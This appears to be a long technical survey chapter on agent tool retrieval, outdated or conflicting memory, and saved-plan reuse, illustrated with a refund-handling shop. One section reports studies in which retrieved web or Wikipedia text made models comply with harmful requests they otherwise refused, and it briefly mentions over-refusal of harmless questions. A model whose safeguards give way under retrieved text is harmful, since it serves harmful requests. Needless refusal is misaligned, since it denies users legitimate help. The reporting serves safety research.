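The last column is the third column divided by the second. With the combined search, the list lacked the right tool in fewer than 2% of requests, so the model's own choices caused about nine tenths of the errors. With the search model trained on ToolBench, the search caused nearly three quarters of the errors. A developer who knows only that an agent picks the right tool 75% of the time therefore can't tell whether to improve the search or the descriptions.

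The combined search performs best but has the lowest figure in the last column. It probably finds the right tool for more of the difficult requests, which may also be harder for the model. Its keyword matching may also bring in more tools with similar names. The results don't separate these explanations for the low figure.

The combined search keeps two indexes of the same tools. When a request arrives, the software ranks the tools once by embedding similarity, which can match "rent a server" with "create a compute instance", and once by keywords, which catch exact product names. It then adds up a score for each tool from its two positions:

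score = 1 / (c + r₁) + 1 / (c + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the tool's ranks in the two lists, and c is a constant, often 60, that keeps first place from counting too much. With c = 60, a tool that ranks fifth in both lists scores 0.031. A tool that ranks first in one and thirtieth in the other scores 0.028, so the tool on which the two searches agree ranks higher.

The search model trained on ToolBench found the right tool almost every time on ToolBench, but its score fell to 78.6% on Alibaba's catalogue, which is a reason not to choose a search method by its benchmark score. Li and colleagues add that retraining such a model after every change isn't practical for a registry whose tools change constantly.

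A short list also saves time and money. With 372 tools in the input, selecting a tool took 56 seconds and about 506,000 tokens on average. With a list of 15, it took 6 seconds and 21,000 tokens. Alibaba measured its own gateway on its own products, so other companies shouldn't expect the same figures, but the saving is so large that most would probably still benefit.

### Does selection collapse when the model sees every tool?

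As calculated earlier, a list of every tool does no better than chance. Repantis and colleagues call this selectivity collapse and blame it for agents' poor choices, but they left testing this explanation with agents to future work.

Li and colleagues' results on ToolBench allow a test of whether the tool list's gain over chance determines how well the model chooses. When the model sees every tool, this gain is zero bits with either 15 or 640 tools, so if it determined accuracy, accuracy should have been poor in both cases. The model's accuracy was 92.4% with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640.

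The collapse seen for the list does not appear when the same formula is applied to the model's choice. A random pick from 15 tools is right 6.7% of the time, and the model did about 14 times better, a gain of 3.8 bits. A random pick from 640 is right 0.16% of the time, and the model did 500 times better, a gain of 9.0 bits. With 640 tools and no help from a search, the model still chose the right one in nearly four out of five cases.

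Accuracy did fall, though, and other effects of long lists could explain it. The model has more text to read and more similar tools to confuse. In a separate test on Alibaba's tools, the model made more malformed calls as the number of tools grew, and the share of requests for which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. For a refund agent, calling no tool is the least harmful of these failures, provided the agent tells the customer that nothing has happened.

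A small registry may not need a tool search. The reasons to add one are the measured loss of accuracy and the cost of the extra text when every tool is listed in the prompt. A developer can check both by running the same requests with and without the search.

### Similar names and short lists

Choosing among tools with nearly identical names is harder than choosing among many unrelated ones. The 370 tools in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* include functions named `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. For each of 120 requests, Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of tools and required it to pick exactly one.

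When the list always had five functions and the right one was among them, Claude picked it 87.1% of the time. When a program adjusted the list's length, showing 2.2 functions on average, Claude picked the right one 93.1% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of short lists because the two percentages cover partly different requests. The short lists left out the right function more often, mainly when the search had ranked a similar function above it.

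Over the 120 requests, the five-function lists led to the right choice 73.3% of the time and the adjusted lists 71.7%. They differed by only two requests, so neither method was clearly better. Always showing only the top-ranked function led to the right choice 65% of the time.

Claude picked the right function from the five-function list 95% of the time on the 78 requests where the search ranked it first, but only 61% of the time on the 23 where the search ranked it second to fifth. In those 23 cases, another function probably looks at least as suitable as the right one, which misleads both the search and the model. Shorter lists lowered Claude's accuracy on the same 23 requests to 48%, because they often left the right function out.

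Some of these errors may be harmless. The benchmark accepts only one function per request, so it may mark `calculate_triangle_area` as wrong even when it gives the same result as `calc_area_triangle`. In the shop, a mix-up between `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit` costs money. Claude also had no option to decline or ask for clarification, which a real agent should have when two tools look equally suitable. Anthropic has released stronger models since Sonnet 4.6, and they may confuse similar names less often.

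He and colleagues found similar mix-ups even after removing duplicates, for example between a Spotify search and a YouTube Music search. The names are easy to tell apart, but the model has to work out from the request which service the user wants. The server prefix that MCP recommends doesn't help the model work that out.

### Tasks that need several tools

A tool search can have a high hit rate and still leave most tasks without all the tools they need. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an embedding search over 121 tools from five MCP servers. When the search returned three tools, at least one was relevant for 97.1% of 140 requests, but on average the list contained only 59.6% of the relevant tools. Returning ten tools raised that share to 90.6% and barely changed the hit rate.

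The direction of this result is credible, but the exact figures aren't. When the list has only one tool, precision (the share of listed tools that are relevant) and the hit rate both measure whether that tool is relevant, so they should be equal, but the paper reports a precision of 92.1% and a hit rate of 85.0%. It also reports that the search saves 99.6% of the tokens for tool descriptions whether the list has one tool or ten, although ten of 121 tools should take up roughly 8% of the original text.

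ToolBench provides better evidence. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trained embedding search that put 68.6% of the needed tools on a list of three, but found the complete set for only 39.7% of the requests. An agent with only two of the three tools it needs may stop or continue without a step. Continuing is worse if the missing tool is the one that checks the delivery date.

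Hong and colleagues use an example to show why ordinary searches leave gaps. A user flying from Chicago to Tokyo wants flights, a hotel, a weather forecast and a currency conversion, but most of the words in the request concern the flight. A search that scores each tool separately gives the three flight tools 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87, the hotel tool 0.80, the weather tool 0.55 and the currency tool 0.32. A list of the top four therefore contains three flight tools and the hotel tool, and leaves out weather and currency. The second and third flight tools add almost nothing to the first, but a search that scores tools separately can't account for that.

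In reranking, a fast search first selects perhaps a few dozen candidates, then a slower model compares each one more closely with the request and re-sorts them. This helps when a relevant tool is too far down the list. But if the reranker scores each tool independently of the others, the three flight tools can stay at the top.

Set-level retrieval scores combinations of tools instead. The method that Hong and colleagues propose works as follows:

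1. It scores every tool against the request and keeps the best 15.
2. It adds the five tools that best complement those 15, judging by which tools appeared together in the training examples. This can bring in the currency tool despite its low score.
3. It forms every possible set of one to five tools from these 20, which gives 21,699 sets.
4. It scores each set and passes the best one to the agent.

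The score of a set E with m tools, for a request x, has two parts:

F(x, E) = Σ zₐᵀ Mₘ z_b + A(x, E)

The method learns a list of numbers z for each tool during training. The sum runs over every pair of tools a and b in the set and measures how well the two tools go together. The matrix Mₘ depends on the size of the set, because two tools can often be used together in large tasks but rarely in small ones. Weather and currency tools appear together in 23% of ToolBench's four-tool sets but in only 0.4% of its two-tool sets. The second part, A, measures how well the set as a whole matches the request.

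Hong and colleagues compared this with other methods on 600 requests and 13,860 web functions. The first two score columns refer to each method's five highest-ranked tools:

| Method | Needed tools found | Complete set found | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 41% | 22% | 19% |
| Embedding search trained on ToolBench | 69% | 61% | 64% |
| Reranking | 81% | 70% | 63% |
| Set-level retrieval | 85% | 78% | 70% |

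Reranking found far more of the needed tools than the embedding search did, but the agent didn't complete more tasks with it. The agent was a small model built on Llama 2, from 2023, and may have been too weak to benefit from the better lists of tools. The completion rates are of historical interest only, but the two retrieval columns don't depend on the agent.

The set-level method also had an advantage in training, because it learned from whether the agent succeeded with the sets it chose. When Hong and colleagues gave the same feedback to ToolGen, a rival method that generates tool names one after another, ToolGen's task completion rate rose from 62% to 67%. This halved the set-level method's lead in completed tasks but barely changed its lead in choosing complete sets, which suggests that scoring whole sets does help.

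The method needs examples to learn which tools go together, and a new registry has few. It found the complete set for 71% of requests involving tools it had not seen in training, and for 62% of requests in entirely new fields. Even in the best result in the table, more than a fifth of tasks did not get a full set of tools.

### Vague requests

Benchmark requests tend to be unusually clear because language models write many of them from the tools' descriptions. In *Tool Retrieval Bridge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ToolBench's requests in everyday language, without technical terms or tool names. They then scored four search methods on how high they ranked the right tools. Scores fell by 31% to 51% for the two keyword searches and by 12% to 31% for the two embedding searches.

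They also trained a small model to turn a vague request back into a specific one before the search. With the best of the four search methods, this recovered between about half and two thirds of the loss and added roughly 0.7 seconds per request. The small model was trained on pairs of original requests and GPT-4o's vague rewrites, so it learned to undo this particular kind of vagueness. It may help less with real customers, who are vague in other ways.

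In some cases, the missing information can't be recovered. One original request was for player statistics for Dota 2 and World of Tanks. The rewritten version mentions only "popular games", yet the tools for those two are still the benchmark's expected answer. A model that fills in the names is guessing, which does little harm in a search for statistics, but an agent that pays refunds should ask the customer which order she means.

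Li and colleagues found that some requests in Alibaba's own traffic were extremely vague, containing only an identification number. On one set of recorded requests, the search included the right tool in its list of 15 only 80.8% of the time. A general model that rewrote the requests raised this to just 82.4%, because it often couldn't tell what kind of object the number referred to. With rules that link the company's number formats to types of object, the figure was 99.5%.

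TRAJECT-Bench has a clear and an indirect version of the same tasks. A clear request might be to sort hotels by review score, and the indirect version to find hotels "with good record". When Claude 4 could choose from every tool in the relevant field, roughly 120 on average, it called exactly the right ones on 85% of the clear requests and 45% of the indirect ones. When an embedding search first cut the list to 20 tools, Claude 4 still did so on 85% of the clear requests, but on 3% of the indirect ones.

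A short list did far more harm than a long one in this case because the search found only 59% of the needed tools for indirect requests, compared with 91% for clear ones. If it found each tool independently at the 59% rate, a task with five tools would have all of them on the list just 7% of the time. The model could often work out from an indirect request which tools it needed, but a search that compares wording could not.

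### Letting the model search for tools

In the setups described so far, the software searches once, using the user's own words, before the model does anything. The model can also search for itself. Alibaba's gateway gives the agent a tool named Tool Search. The model calls it like any other tool, with a query it has written, and the gateway returns the definitions of the best matches. The model can then call one of those tools or search again with different words. The gateway applies the user's permissions to both search results and calls, so the agent can't discover or use a tool that its user isn't allowed to have.

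Searching again helps with indirect requests because the agent knows more after the first few steps. He and colleagues tested this with software that repeats the search before every step of the agent's reasoning. Claude 4 then called exactly the right tools on 47% of the indirect requests, compared with 3% when the software searched only once. This was about as good as when it saw every tool in the field. But calling the right tools more often didn't lead to more correct answers. Claude 4 gave the right final answer on 44% of these requests, compared with 52% when it saw all the field's tools and planned its calls in one go.

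Repeated searches also help with steps that the user never mentions. For example, an agent must set up a private network before it can create a load balancer on Alibaba Cloud, but a search for "load balancer" may not return the tool that sets up the network. In a registry of 3,616 tools, a single search returned all the tools needed for the preparatory steps in 24.5% of requests. This rose to 56.1% when the model could search again, but was zero for requests that needed long chains of tools.

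The most reliable method was to work out the dependencies in advance. The gateway compares the tools' schemas, finds which tools need an identifier that another tool creates, and adds the necessary tools to the search results. This returned every preparatory tool for all the test requests without further searches. But it works only for dependencies visible in the schemas. The schema of `issue_refund`, for example, would not show that the agent must read the refund policy first, so the shop would have to add that rule by hand.

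### Wrong arguments, invented tools and repeated calls

A call to the right tool can still have the wrong arguments. Claude 4's arguments scored 84% on TRAJECT-Bench's clear requests and 79% on the indirect ones, a much smaller drop than in its choice of tools. They scored 78% on tasks where each call needs an earlier result. He and colleagues found that models often choose a tool by its description and give too little attention to the inputs it requires. For example, a model might choose a flight search that accepts only airport codes when it has only a city's name. Kimi K2 made this mistake much less often than the other models, which He and colleagues attribute to its training in tool use.

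An invented tool is usually less dangerous than an invented argument. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, an MCP server returns an error and nothing happens. If it makes up an order number that happens to belong to another customer, the call may well succeed. These benchmarks score a call to a tool that doesn't exist the same as a call to the wrong tool.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how agents handle changed interfaces. He and colleagues checked that their tools worked and corrected the descriptions before testing any models. A benchmark would have to change some tools partway through the test to measure how agents cope with an outdated description.

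Models also make unnecessary calls. One fetched the codes of all airports to answer a question about Zurich's airport, and another called railway tools in a task about flights. These calls only waste time and tokens, but an unnecessary call to `cancel_order` could cancel an order the customer wants, and a second call to `issue_refund` could refund a customer twice. Inclusion ignores extra calls, so an agent could make both of these mistakes and still get full marks. Exact match would penalise the cancellation, but no more than it would penalise an unnecessary weather lookup.

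Many tests can't show the damage that repeated calls cause. During training, Hong and colleagues' agent received stored responses instead of calling live services, so a repeated call returned the same text and had no other effect. Using stored responses makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can't show the harm done when a connection breaks after a payment and the agent pays again.

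A better test for an agent that acts would compare the shop's records after the run with those a correct run would leave. A duplicate refund would count as a failure even if the customer received an accurate reply. The test would also need to weight errors by the harm they cause, since one wrong payment can do more harm than many wasted searches.

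## Experiments on outdated and conflicting information

The tool experiments used accurate descriptions and working services. In practice, an agent's documents and memories can be wrong even if nobody attacks it, because facts change after someone records them. When the shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, its agent can mishandle the change in four ways. The search may return only the old policy. It may return both policies, and the model may follow the old one. The model may state the new period correctly when asked, but still refund a customer on day 45. Or it may apply the new period but keep offering free return labels until day 60, which made sense only under the old policy.

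Better search helps only when the agent hasn't found the new policy. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the other three failures are common too, at least in tests designed to provoke them.

### The search returns only the old fact

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, measured how often a model acts on an outdated note when it has no other information. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In 150 scenarios, the model needed a stored note to choose correctly among three actions. For example, it had to book the user's usual airline. When the note named an airline the user no longer preferred, the models chose that airline in 92% to 100% of cases. Without a note, they did about as well as random guessing.

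Following the note is reasonable when it is the only evidence, so the risk depends mostly on how often stored facts are out of date. By the earlier freshness formula, an agent that always followed an index updated weekly would, about 11% of the time, apply the wrong version of a policy that changes monthly. None of the three options let the model ask the user or look up the preference, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done either.

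### Both facts are retrieved and the old one wins

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of 455 numbered statements, in which a later statement replaces any earlier one that contradicts it. Of the 100 questions, 74 had both an outdated and a current answer in the history. A keyword search selected the statements shown to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024.

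With about four retrieved statements per question, the model answered 45% of the questions correctly. With about 34, it answered 32% correctly, although the current statement was among those retrieved every time. On the 74 questions with an outdated answer, accuracy fell from 26% to 12%. The search had already found both the outdated and the current statement when it retrieved about four, so the extra text seems to have made an already difficult choice harder. Accuracy also fell with a longer history of 2,310 statements, from 69% to 58%.

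Poikarayil and colleagues then tested whether an outdated statement does more harm than an irrelevant one. For each of the 74 questions, they showed the model the current statement and three unrelated ones, and then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. They told both models in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer. With the replacement, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model. In all 50 cases where the replacement made an answer wrong, the model gave the outdated answer.

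The size of the drop may be specific to this benchmark, because many of its "current" facts are false. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. Both models answered "Kyd" when given only the later statement. When they were given both statements, what they had learned in training may have inclined them towards Beaumarchais. A model is unlikely to have learned a small shop's old refund period in training, so it may reject that kind of outdated information more easily.

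### How STALE tests unannounced changes

Numbered statements make it clear which fact is newer and what it replaces. People usually mention a change in passing, without saying which earlier facts it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In some, the earlier and later remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact makes a different fact outdated. For example, a user who cycles to work later says she broke her leg playing basketball. The injury rules out cycling for now, but she doesn't mention her commute.

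To create a scenario, the researchers chose one of 104 personal attributes, such as a person's home, diet or work hours. A language model invented a person and wrote a remark that gave the attribute a value. Another model wrote a later remark that made this value outdated without openly correcting it. A model then checked that both remarks sounded natural, that they conflicted and that the conflict was only implied. The researchers had failed pairs regenerated.

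Models turned each remark into a separate conversation, and the researchers placed the two conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. The rest of the history came from unrelated conversations in another benchmark. Human experts reviewed and edited every scenario.

Each scenario has three test questions, which makes 1,200 in total:

- State resolution asks directly about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
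- Premise resistance makes a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a bike that the user "rides every day".
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for help that depends on the new fact without mentioning either, such as a commuting plan for this week.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. In the table, the first number in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second for changes that affect a different fact:

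| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% / 21.5% | 1% / 0% | 21.5% / 7.5% | 14.6% |
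| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5% / 9% | 1.5% / 0% | 21.5% / 6.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5% / 5.5% | 1.5% / 5% | 8% / 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 2.6% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own repair method. Four other memory systems scored between 5% and 8%, slightly less than GPT-4o mini scored when it read the history without a memory system. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so these memory systems might do better with a current model.

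Premise resistance was by far the hardest test. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of changes to the same fact when asked directly, but rejected the outdated premise in only 30% of those scenarios. This matters for the shop because customers often build the old rule into their requests, as in "I'm still within my 60 days, so please refund my card."

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions that relentless dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A careful agent might ask before changing the stored address. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have scored higher because it also wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers.

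### Finding a change without acting on it

To find out why memory systems fail, Chao and colleagues examined LightMem's searches. For requests like the commuting plan, the top 20 results included the new information 68% of the time, but LightMem still answered wrongly in 79% of those cases. For requests that assumed the old fact, it failed 99% of the time even when its search found the new one.

Much of the problem arises earlier, when LightMem stores the new information and compares it with the three most similar old entries. The outdated entry was among those three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, with no mark showing which was current.

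Models without a memory system also often fail to use a changed fact even when they can recognise the change. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% when asked directly whether a fact had changed, but 39% when it had to use the new fact in its advice. Chao and colleagues examined this model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the text influences the output. When the model gave correct advice, it tended to put relatively more weight on the newer conversation. Each group had at most 20 answers, and the pattern doesn't establish what caused the correct advice.

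### What CUPMEM does when it writes memory

CUPMEM tries to settle conflicts as soon as new information arrives. After each conversation, it takes these steps:

1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation and files them under fixed categories, such as health or daily routine.
2. It gathers old memories from the same categories and from others that the change might affect, plus a few similar ones from the rest of the store. A broken leg, for example, leads it to check memories about commuting.
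3. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. After the injury, the user's way of getting to work might be unknown.
4. When the user asks something later, CUPMEM relies only on memories still marked as active. It treats stale ones as history, and it won't use an old value as a premise if the current one is unknown.

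This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The checks across categories seem to work, because CUPMEM recognised changes that affect a different fact almost as often as changes to the same fact. It was much weaker at using the changes. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o mini scored 32% and 43% on implicit policy adaptation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without it. An agent may therefore need both a better memory and a stronger model.

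CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It could also miss a change that fits none of its fixed categories. Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often CUPMEM discards a memory that is still correct. That error could lead the shop to ask a customer for the same information again or ignore a preference she still has.

### Do larger models do better?

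In STALE, larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. Qwen3.5 scored 31.3% with 27 billion parameters and 14.6% with 9 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 beat its nano version. Size was less useful for predicting scores across families, as Llama 3.3 came last despite having 70 billion parameters. Poikarayil and colleagues also got better results from their larger model, but it was also from a newer generation, so the gain may not come from its size.

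Hu and Ramachandran found a case in which larger models do worse. They wrote another 150 scenarios in which the input includes the current value from an authoritative source, but an old note contradicts it. For example, a calendar shows a meeting in Room B, while the note says Room A. When the note was plain, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time, and the three larger models almost never did. When the note had the strongest set of cues that it was current, such as a later date, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest 100%.

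The researchers varied the note's label, date, apparent source and position independently to separate their effects. A later date increased reliance on the note by 52 and 56 percentage points in the two larger models, but by only 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. Dating the note just one day later was enough to produce this increase. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points, regardless of model size. The date also had a strong effect on two larger Llama models, but hardly any on the smallest.

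The three studies are therefore consistent. In STALE and in Poikarayil and colleagues' tests, the newer information was always correct, so a model that gave more weight to order scored higher. Hu and Ramachandran gave the wrong information a later date, and the larger models, which were better at reading dates, made more errors. In all three studies, the larger models tested still followed outdated information in some conditions. Stronger models have appeared since, and a shop would have to test those itself.

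### Comparing remedies

Adding a date and a source to each item costs only a few tokens per item, provided the software recorded them in the first place. Hu and Ramachandran compared this with unmarked items and with removing the outdated item altogether:

| Share of correct actions | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both items, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
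| Outdated item removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the item with the latest date gives the wrong answer when that item has less authority. Suppose the shop changes its policy on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent saves a summary of a chat in which an employee mentioned 60 days. The summary is newer, but the agent should follow the policy. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, telling the model to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes worsened the results. Hu and Ramachandran also marked the authoritative item in the input, following an approach by Reddy and Challaram. This reduced the two larger models' reliance on a note dated one day later, by 42 and 33 points, but hardly helped the smaller models.

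Removing the old item worked best, but the researchers already knew which item was outdated. Software has to detect this itself, and many systems let the latest entry overwrite the previous one. *MoM* (2026) tests a case in which overwriting fails. Two reports give different locations for an object, with no sign of which is newer or more reliable, and a later check shows which is correct. Before that check, a system that keeps only the last report it received is right half the time and has no record of the disagreement.

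The memory system proposed in *MoM* records both locations as disputed and chooses one when the check arrives. After the check, it answered correctly in 97.9% of 140 trials. A store that kept all the reports but left the model to resolve them for each question reached 57.1%, although the model detected the conflict 96.4% of the time. These results suggest that keeping both versions helps only if the memory system later settles which is right.

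Replacing entries on write also takes more computation, since the software has to compare each new entry with older ones. To limit this, the software described in *LatticeMind* (2026) compares entries by date and strength of evidence, and calls a language model only if that doesn't resolve the conflict. It marks the losing entry as contested or superseded instead of deleting it, so a later check can reverse a mistake.

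A fixed recency rule in code is cheap and gives the same result every time. In *MemTxn* (2026), the software groups conflicting entries C about the same fact and selects

Resolve(C) = arg max ν(q), for q in C

where ν(q) is the position of entry q in time, so the latest entry wins. The paper acknowledges that this applies a rule about order and doesn't establish which entry is true. In the shop, Thursday's chat summary would beat Wednesday's policy every time. The shop could rank policies above chat summaries and compare dates only within each group, but an old policy page would then beat a manager's correction from this morning.

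The code also has to detect when two entries conflict. *MemTxn* compares entries only if they have the same key or their wording overlaps by at least 60%. It would therefore not compare an entry about the "headphones refund period" with one about the "headphones return window" if their keys differed, because they share only one of five distinct words, an overlap of 20%. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that a detector based on opposing words found only 18% of conflicting sets of memories.

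Sometimes a memory system should keep two conflicting notes because each is correct under different conditions. A customer may want refunds on her card when she is abroad and store credit when she is at home. A recency rule would keep only the preference she mentioned last. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, scores such cases separately and requires the answer to match each preference to its condition.

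Checking the live source before acting avoids much of this, but it adds a call and some delay. In Hu and Ramachandran's scenarios with a current calendar or similar source, models without an old note chose correctly at least 98% of the time. When the input also included a note with a misleading date, the same current information often did not help. An agent should therefore leave the old memory out of the input once it has the live value, as long as the source is reliable for that fact.

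A live check can still fail if the source is down or wrong, or if the fact changes between the check and the action. The agent also has to identify which facts need checking, unless the payment function already enforces the relevant rule, as it could for the refund period. The only live source for a customer's preference may be the customer, so the agent has to ask her.

### Does harmless text weaken refusals?

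Retrieved text can also affect whether a model agrees to a harmful request. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models from 2024 and earlier, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and was still 7.9% when two other models had judged the paragraphs safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 0.3% without retrieval and only 0.7% with paragraphs judged safe.

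In a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe paragraphs, some models had used harmless information for a harmful purpose. Others had added information from their training, despite an instruction to use only the paragraphs. The retrieval condition also introduced that instruction, so the paragraphs may not explain the whole change.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the open web. GPT-4o mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 85% to 89% with it. The researchers didn't control whether the retrieved pages were harmless, so these figures don't isolate the effect of harmless text.

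Safety reminders in the prompt had mixed results, although Yu and colleagues conclude that they fail to prevent the decline. On a second set of requests, Llama 3.2 refused 82% of the time without retrieval and 61% with one of the web search agents, and the reminders brought the rate back to 82%. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 86% to 47% and recovered only to 67% with the reminders.

Adding a search tool also changes more than the text a model reads. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) notes that agents may carry out requests that the same models refuse in chat, and examines which part of the agent's input is responsible. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these influences. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, each with a web page to fetch, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

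The average rating was 1.80 with no page and 2.25 with a relevant page that opposed the harmful act, such as a safety warning. With off-topic pages, the rating was about the same as with no page. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a warning can prompt a model to use related knowledge from its training.

The rating also depended on how the page reached the model. Across all relevant pages, including some that supported the harmful act, it was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, 2.44 when the model fetched the same page before seeing the request, and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the text into the prompt. Most of the increase therefore came from the text, but making the tool call for a harmful purpose added to it.

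Six commercial models also gave more harmful answers with warning pages, but the increases were below 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The largest increase was 0.61, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports less alarming results for five open models. The models gave unsafe responses most often when the documents contained the harmful answer. Documents on the same topic but without the answer made only Qwen2.5-7B clearly less safe. Phi's rate of unsafe responses rose slightly, and the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed at or below their levels without retrieval. Responses were safest with random harmless documents, partly because the models said they couldn't find the answer. A longer input therefore doesn't weaken refusals by itself.

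The two 2026 studies agree more closely than their averages suggest. Both include Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With the warning pages, Qwen's rating in Nawal and colleagues' test rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama's rose only slightly and Gemma's didn't rise. Harmless text on a harmful topic clearly weakens refusals in some models and barely affects others. A developer needs to test the chosen model with retrieval switched on, because a refusal rate measured in a plain chat may not hold when the model uses retrieved text.

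Retrieval can also cause the opposite error, where a model refuses a harmless question because the retrieved text contains harmful material. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) covers such cases.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Most of these experiments score a written answer. Hu and Ramachandran score a choice of action, but no tool runs, and the calendar entry is already in the input as text. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would look up the current rule before paying a refund. An agent that checked might make fewer mistakes than the scores suggest.

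Other differences could make real errors more harmful. An agent can send money before anyone reads its reasoning, whereas a person who gets outdated advice may notice the mistake before following it. The tests also end after each answer, so they can't measure how often an agent saves a mistake and repeats it, as it might with the headphones refund.

The scores also don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because researchers chose scenarios in which a fact had changed. In a shop, most stored facts are probably current. An agent could do well on STALE by treating every old memory as unreliable, but it would annoy customers by asking again for details that are still correct. A test for deployed agents would need to include many unchanged facts and count unnecessary questions as well as wrong actions.

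The refusal studies mainly rate what a model writes, so they can't show whether it would complete a harmful task with its tools. A model may also call a tool before it refuses in writing. When Nawal and colleagues let 11 models decide whether to retrieve information, ten retrieved it for at least 5% of the harmful requests.

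## Experiments on reusing saved plans

In most published tests, agents that reuse saved plans complete more tasks than agents that start afresh, or complete them for less money. But they also repeat mistakes from earlier runs. An outdated plan can determine a whole series of actions, whereas an outdated fact is one input to a decision. If the software counts every completed task as a success, a bad plan can look better each time the agent uses it.

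### From a finished task to a reusable plan

Software can save a finished task in several forms. A raw run is the full record of the agent's actions and their results. A lesson is a sentence or two of advice drawn from that record, such as "check the delivery date before offering a refund". A workflow, or plan template, lists the steps in order, with placeholders in place of the original case's details. The refund plan that the shop's agent saved in August is a workflow.

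Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, describe how an agent that uses websites can build up workflows as it works:

1. After each task, a language model reads the record and judges whether the agent succeeded.
2. If it did, a model picks out routines that could recur. From an order for dry cat food on Amazon, it would keep the product search and replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder.
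3. The software stores each routine under a short description. Each step contains a description of the web page, the agent's reasoning and its action.
4. On later tasks for the same website, the software adds the stored workflows to the model's input.

Workflows can build on one another. The agent first saved a workflow for finding a place on a map by name. It then used the first steps of that workflow to look up a place's zip code, and saved the longer sequence as another workflow.

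An agent with a larger collection of saved plans has to search it. *MAGNET* (2026), a system for agents that operate apps through their screens, compares each new instruction with the names of the stored workflows by cosine similarity and passes the closest workflows to the model. As with documents, the similarity score doesn't show whether a plan is still current.

### Advice or automatic execution

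In these systems, the model reads a workflow as advice, but chooses every action itself and can depart from the plan. Software can also turn a workflow into a function that runs all the steps in sequence without calling the model between steps.

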